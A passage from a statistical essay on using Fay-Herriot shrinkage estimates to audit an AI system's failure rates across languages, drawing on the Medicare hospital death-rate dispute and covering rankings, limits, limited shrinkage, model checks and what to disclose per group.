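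The Fay-Herriot estimate is nearly three times as accurate as the tuned correction in an ordinary language, but the least accurate of the four in the badly served one. It relies most on the grader, which, like the system, does badly in that language. Shrinkage towards the average grade, f̄, does better there partly by accident, because the grader's shared bias makes f̄ a poor target in every language and the method therefore gives more weight to the human labels.

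The human labels do contain evidence of the problem in the badly served language, where the tuned estimate averages 20% and the regression predicts 10.8%. The two figures typically differ by about 2.8 points, so an auditor who compared them would notice a gap of nine points. The gap is not visible from the combined estimate of 12% alone.

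## What the combined estimates can and cannot be used to decide

The case for publishing Fay-Herriot estimates in an audit assumes that combined estimates are closer to the true failure rates on average, that average accuracy is what the audit needs, and that the covariates predict failure rates about equally well for every group. The evidence so far supports the first assumption, although in some tests about three in ten groups got a worse estimate. Whether the other two hold depends on how the reader wants to use the figures.

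### Describing all the groups

If a developer wants a table of failure rates for every language, accuracy averaged across the languages is a sensible goal. Suppose the invented audit checks 40 cases in each of 24 languages, and the regression predicts a failure rate of 8% for all of them. The true rates for 23 languages follow the model, but the true rate for the last is 20%. Over all 24 languages, the combined estimates have a typical error of 2.7 percentage points, compared with 4.4 for the direct estimates, even though the combined estimate for the last language is off by about ten points.

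The combined estimates are less suitable for describing how much the languages differ. In the model, the standard deviation is 2 points for the true rates, 4.7 for the direct estimates, and only 0.8 for the combined estimates. In an audit of 100 ordinary languages, two or three would have true rates above 12%, but about 23 would have direct estimates that high, and almost certainly none would have combined estimates that high.

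*Statistical Issues in Assessing Hospital Performance* (Ash, Fienberg and colleagues, 2012) suggests publishing a second set of estimates that reproduces the spread of the true values. When every group has the same sampling variance D, a simple way to do this is to weight the direct estimate by √γ instead of γ. With 40 cases, the weight rises from 0.18 to 0.42. This restores the standard deviation of 2 points but raises the typical error for an ordinary language from 1.8 points to 2.1.

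### Finding the worst group

When all languages have the same sample size and the same regression estimate, shrinkage does not change their order. So the language with the 20% failure rate ranks first without a tie in only about half of such audits, whichever estimate the auditor uses.

Ranking languages by their combined estimates can put them in the wrong order when sample sizes differ. A language with a true failure rate of 20% and 40 checked cases has an average combined estimate of 10.1%, while one with a true rate of 12% and 400 checked cases averages 10.7%. The second language would therefore tend to rank as worse, even though it fails less often. Ranking by the direct estimates has the opposite fault, since small samples produce most of the highest and lowest rates.

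The subgroup at the top of a ranking also needs its own kind of interval. *Selective and marginal selective inference for exceptional groups* (Hoff and Tokdar, 2025) gives the example of a study that samples test scores to find an underperforming school. The county superintendent may be content with an interval that is right 95% of the time, averaged over whichever school comes out worst. The staff of a particular school care about how often the interval is right when the study picks their school. Hoff and Tokdar prove that an interval that guarantees this second kind of coverage has infinite expected width. They offer approximate intervals with finite width, but these get wider as coverage for the selected group improves.

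### Judging one group against a limit

Suppose the auditor will report any language whose failure rate is above 15%. For the language whose true rate is 20%, she can expect 8 failures in 40 cases, which gives a combined estimate of 10.1%. The estimate exceeds 15% only if she finds at least 19 failures, which has a chance of about 1 in 12,000. A reader who compares the published estimate with the 15% limit will almost certainly conclude that the language is within the limit.

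These figures use a fixed A of 0.0004. If the auditor instead estimates A from the same 24 languages, the outlier raises the estimate of A to about 0.001 on average, and the outlier's combined estimate rises to about 12%. That is still under the limit, and the larger A makes the estimates for the other 23 languages noisier.

The direct estimate crosses the limit at 7 failures, so it flags the badly served language 71% of the time. About 5% of ordinary languages also have 7 or more failures in 40 cases, which adds an average of 1.2 false alarms from the other 23 languages. More than half of the languages on the auditor's list would be there by chance, and a developer who investigated them all might reasonably stop trusting the list.

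### The dispute over hospital death rates

Medicare, the US health insurance program for older people, has faced this problem in public. In 2007 its Hospital Compare website began publishing hospitals' death rates for heart attack patients within 30 days of admission. The model adjusts for the patients' ages and illnesses, then shrinks each hospital's result towards the national average for similar patients. It doesn't use information about the hospitals themselves, such as how many heart attacks they treat.

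Silber, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2010) examined the model using records of 208,157 patients at 3,629 hospitals. Silber (2019) recounts in *When Public Reporting Misleads the Public* that the published rates made the smallest fifth of hospitals look average. When the researchers pooled those hospitals' patients, the risk of death was 50% higher than at the largest fifth. The model gave a small hospital's own results a weight of only about 0.05, so about 95% of its rating came from the national figure.

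George, Ročková and colleagues later tested a remedy in *Mortality Rate Estimation and Standardization for Public Reporting* (2015). They let the shrinkage target depend on the number of heart attack patients a hospital treats. They fitted models to two years of data and predicted deaths in the following six months. They also matched each patient at the smallest hospitals with five similar patients at the largest.

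| Patients | Observed deaths | Predicted, Medicare's model | Predicted, with volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,302 at the smallest hospitals | 28.3% | 23.1% | 28.4% |
| 6,510 similar patients at the largest | 19.8% | 21.6% | 20.7% |

Medicare's model missed most of the gap. George and colleagues call the belief that shrinkage can do no harm an illusion, because shrinkage helps only if the target is right.

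George and colleagues rated a hospital as high-mortality if its whole 95% interval lay above the national rate. Of 4,396 hospitals, 30 got that rating with Medicare's model and 1,028 got it with a model that included volume, staffing and the ability to perform certain heart procedures. The 1,028 included 906 of the 1,116 hospitals in the smallest quarter, none of which had got that rating with Medicare's model.

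The committee of statisticians behind Ash and colleagues' report, which Medicare's administrators had commissioned, had already considered using volume. It defended shrinkage itself. A hospital with two heart attack patients can only have an observed death rate of 0%, 50% or 100%, while its true rate is almost certainly between 5% and 25%. But the committee neither endorsed nor rejected volume as a covariate, and raised three concerns:

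- A good small hospital would be pulled towards the poor results of other small hospitals.
- Low volume may be a result of poor care, if patients and doctors avoid a hospital with a bad record.
- Small hospitals may have sicker patients in ways that the records don't capture, so that low volume stands in for illness rather than poor care.

It gave higher priority to other hospital characteristics, such as the number of beds, and thought that volume from earlier years would probably cause little trouble. George and colleagues partly answered the concern about cause and effect by showing that death rates were also related to the number of beds each hospital had in 2008, before any of the deaths in their data. They acknowledge that matching can't rule out unrecorded differences in illness.

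The concern about good small hospitals is harder to dismiss. George and colleagues concede that such a hospital may be unable to offset its peers' results. Silber replies that the estimates would still be less biased on average, and that the existing model rates small hospitals as average however good or bad they are. He is right about patients choosing between hospitals, who are better off knowing that small ones tend to do worse. But when a hospital has only a handful of patients, its "high mortality" rating is based mostly on other hospitals' patients, which is a poor reason to penalize it.

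Ash (2013), a member of the committee, later criticized the decision to leave out hospital characteristics, because without them the model makes every small hospital look extremely close to average. According to Silber, Medicare still hadn't changed the model by 2019.

An auditor can use George and colleagues' method of checking groups together. Suppose 20 small languages have 40 checked cases each and an average failure rate of 12%, but the regression has no covariate for size and predicts 8%. The combined estimates then average 8.7%. Forty cases are too few to show that any one language's estimate is wrong, but all 800 together give a failure rate of about 12% with a standard error of 1.1 points, which shows that the estimates are too low on average. Adding a covariate for size to the regression would largely correct this.

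The same check misses a single outlier. If one of the 20 languages fails 20% of the time and the rest fail 8% of the time, the pooled rate is 8.6% and the combined estimates average 8.1%, a gap of half a percentage point that is too small to notice.

### Limits on shrinkage, heavier tails and matched totals

In the early 1970s, Bradley Efron and Carl Morris proposed limiting how far shrinkage can move any one estimate. The auditor calculates the Fay-Herriot estimate, but if it is more than a chosen distance from the direct estimate, she moves the direct estimate only that far toward it. Fay and Herriot used a "compromise" of this kind in 1979.

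Capping the adjustment at one standard error, √D, means that an estimate based on 40 cases can move at most 4.3 points. With 8 failures in 40 cases, the estimate moves from 20% to 15.7%, whereas without the cap it would move to 10.1%. The table compares these three estimates in the audit of 24 languages with a 15% limit.

| Estimate | Failures needed to exceed 15% | Chance of catching the language at 20% | False alarms among the other 23 | Typical error, ordinary language |
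|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fay-Herriot | 19 | 0.01% | 0 | 1.8 points |
| Fay-Herriot, limited to one standard error | 8 | 56% | 0.5 | 2.3 points |
| Direct | 7 | 71% | 1.2 | 4.3 points |

Limited shrinkage keeps most of the gain in accuracy and more than half the chance of finding the outlier. It's also easy to explain to the people who have to act on the results. The limit of one standard error is arbitrary, though, and an auditor should set it before seeing the data.

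The auditor could also replace the bell curve for u. Ash and colleagues recommend that Medicare consider distributions with heavier tails, such as Student's t or a mixture, which allow a few groups to be very far from the regression. Like the mixture of Beta distributions, these shrink an extreme direct estimate less than the bell curve does. But with few languages, the auditor has to assume the shape of the tails.

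*Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* adapts the amount of borrowing by giving each regression coefficient its own variance between areas. It tests this on simulated mathematics scores, with a standard deviation of 40, for small racial groups within US states.

| States | Method | Coverage of 95% intervals | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the nation | Standard shrinkage | 72% | 6.3 |
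| Similar to the nation | Adaptive borrowing | 93% | 13.6 |
| Unlike the nation | Standard shrinkage | 50% | 8.4 |
| Unlike the nation | Adaptive borrowing | 93% | 13.5 |

The adaptive method's intervals were far more reliable, but its estimates were less accurate, even in the unusual states. The method may therefore suit an audit that has to judge particular groups, but it is a poor choice for producing a table of best guesses.

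Benchmarking, or rescaling the estimates to match a reliable total, is a weaker protection. If the overall failure rate is 9% and the combined estimates average 8.5% when weighted by traffic, the auditor multiplies each estimate by 9/8.5. This removes a bias that all languages share and makes the estimates agree with the published total. But it would raise the badly served language's estimate only from 10.1% to 10.7%. If that language has 1% of the traffic, an estimate that is ten points too low reduces the weighted average by only 0.1 points, and rescaling spreads that correction over every language.

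### The probability of exceeding a limit

A single estimate is a poor basis for a yes-or-no decision because it leaves out the uncertainty. Ash and colleagues discuss a US law that penalizes hospitals when their readmissions exceed the expected number. The law treats a hospital with 11 readmissions when 10 were expected like one with 110 when 100 were expected, although the evidence against the first hospital is much weaker. They recommend calculating the probability that a hospital's true ratio of readmissions to expected readmissions is above 1, and imposing the penalty only if that probability exceeds a chosen threshold.

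An auditor can do the same for a failure rate, but the answer depends heavily on the assumed distribution of true rates. The next table gives the probability that a language's failure rate is above 15%. The mixture is the earlier one, in which 5% of languages belong to a badly served group with an average failure rate of 30%. The last column uses only the language's own cases and treats all failure rates as equally plausible beforehand.

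| Failures in 40 cases | Fay-Herriot, bell curve | Mixture | Own cases only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.1% | 4% | 58% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 20% | 85% |
| 12 | 5% | 95% | 99% |

With 8 failures, the probability can be anything from negligible to 85%. The bell-curve column rules out by assumption the kind of language the auditor is looking for, and the last column doesn't account for most languages being far from 15%. I would trust the mixture more, but its 5% is a guess.

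The threshold for acting should depend on the consequences of each kind of error. If missing a badly served language is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the auditor should act whenever the probability that the language is badly served is above 10%.

Often the best action is to check more cases. Suppose she draws a new random sample of 200 from every language with at least 7 failures in its first 40. On average, about two languages qualify, which adds about 400 checks to the original 960. A language with a true failure rate of 20% will have a rate above 15% in the new sample about 95% of the time, while one with a true rate of 10% will do so about 1% of the time. Judging each language by the new cases alone also avoids the selection problem that Hoff and Tokdar describe, because an unlucky first sample doesn't affect the second.

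The first stage is the weak point because it misses the badly served language 29% of the time. Lowering the threshold to 5 failures reduces the miss rate to 8%, but sends about six languages to the second stage instead of two.

### Checks of the model

An auditor can also look for signs that the model fits a particular group badly. The simplest is the gap between the direct estimate and the regression, divided by the gap's standard deviation, √(A + D). For 8 failures in 40 cases, the gap is 12 points, or 2.5 standard deviations. In 41% of audits, at least one of the 23 ordinary languages will have 8 or more failures, so a gap this large is less alarming than it would be if the auditor had checked only one language.

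Statistics Canada has studied more refined checks that aim to show whether the direct or the combined estimate is better for a given group. *Two local diagnostics to evaluate the efficiency of the empirical best predictor* tests them on simulated unemployment rates for 140 Canadian cities. The simulation places four cities five standard deviations (4.4 percentage points) from the regression and gives them very different sample sizes. The following table shows the difficulty any such check faces, assuming an unemployment rate of about 10% in each of the four cities and known values of β, A and D. Errors are in percentage points.

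| People in the sample | Typical error, direct | Typical error, combined | Gap, in standard errors of the direct estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | 4.3 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| 501 | 1.3 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| 3,773 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 8.9 |

In the smallest city, the combined estimate is better despite the outlier. In the two largest, the direct estimate is better and the gap is easy to see. The city with 100 people is harder to judge, because the direct estimate is more accurate but a gap of 1.5 standard errors is not unusual among 140 cities. Many languages in an audit will be similarly hard to judge.

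Data thinning checks the model as a whole by splitting each direct estimate into a training part and a test part. If the training part contains a share s of the information, it behaves like a direct estimate with variance D/s, and the test part behaves like one with variance D/(1 − s). Unlike leaving out whole languages, data thinning tests the model on languages for which it has some data, which is how the auditor will use it.

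A small s makes the training data noisier than the real data, which favors simpler models that shrink more. An s close to 1 makes the test data so noisy that the scores become unstable. Kawano and colleagues show that no single value of s is best for every set of models. In simulations based on the American Community Survey, they used thinning to choose how much to smooth estimates between neighboring areas. Thinning performed about as well as established criteria, and its performance varied much less between sampling designs.

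This makes thinning useful for choosing covariates, but it measures the average error over all groups, so it has little power to reveal a single outlier. With an even split of the 24-language audit, the language at 20% adds about 5 squared points to the average squared error, but noise in the test parts alone makes that average uncertain by more than 10 squared points.

### What to disclose for each group

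Readers will use the same table for different purposes, so an audit report should give more than the combined estimate. Ash and colleagues note that Medicare reported only whether a hospital had fewer than 25 cases, and that the actual number would show readers when the evidence is weak. Where publishing small counts could identify people, they suggest relying on the estimate and its interval to convey the same caution.

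For the language with 8 failures, a full entry could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Evidence | 8 failures in 40 cases from 40 users, drawn at random in October |
| Direct estimate | 20%, with a 95% interval from 9% to 36% |
| Regression estimate | 8%, with the covariates listed |
| Weight on the language's own cases | 0.18 |
| Combined estimate | 10.1%, with a 95% interval from 6.6% to 13.7% (average coverage over languages, not for this one) |
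| Gap between direct and regression estimates | 12 points, or 2.5 standard deviations |
| Probability that the rate exceeds 15% | 0.4% with a bell curve, 20% with a mixture |
| Decision | Check 200 more cases before judging this language against the limit |

The two intervals disagree about whether the rate could be above 15%, and the entry should leave that disagreement in plain sight.
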